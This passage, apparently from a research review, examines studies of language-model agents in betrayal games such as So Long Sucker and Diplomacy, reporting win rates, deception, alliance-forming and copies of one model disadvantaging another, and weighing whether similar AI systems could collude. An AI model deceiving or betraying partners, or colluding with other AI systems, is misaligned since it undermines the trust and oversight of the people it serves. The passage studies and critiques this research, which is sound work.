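The effect of a game's length is clearest in *So Long Sucker*, an informal study from January 2026 named after a four-player game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. To win, a player must eventually betray an ally. In short games of about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 9%. In games of about 54 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini won 90%. The other two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, won almost none of the long games.

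These figures need caution. The post counts 162 games in all. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a later account of the project, reports 146 games between AI players and a 70% win rate for Gemini in the complex ones. The study shows which models do best when betrayal is compulsory, but it can't show whether longer games make agents more likely to betray when they have a choice.

### Familiar games, low stakes and identical players

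Language models' training data probably contains many accounts of *Survivor* and Diplomacy players betraying their allies. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that agents deceive and form alliances in Werewolf and Avalon, which are also well-known games of deception. An agent may therefore break a pact because players of such games usually do. Duffy and colleagues argue that a game as open-ended as Diplomacy is hard to memorize. That is true of particular moves, but a model could still have learned what kind of behaviour the game calls for. Exclusion and Ali's bargaining games are new designs, so this concern applies less to them.

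Elimination from these games has no lasting consequences, so the remaining agents have no real reason to fear being next. Murphy acknowledges that the models receive no explicit reward for winning and might behave differently if more were at stake. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident outside games in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents organized themselves on a shared message board, with roles that nobody had designed. The incident is evidence that agents can join forces without instructions, but it does not show how they treat members they no longer need.

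Many of the players are also copies of one model, as were all three of Ali's representatives and France's six opponents in Diplomacy. A habit peculiar to that model can then look like a general feature of AI agents. Results from copies are relevant to the argument that AI systems that reason alike could trust one another to divide their gains honestly. Copies of GPT-4.1 left one copy worse off in 15 of 24 majority votes. But each had instructions to serve a different group, and only one could choose the final offer, so they were not in the similar positions that the argument requires.
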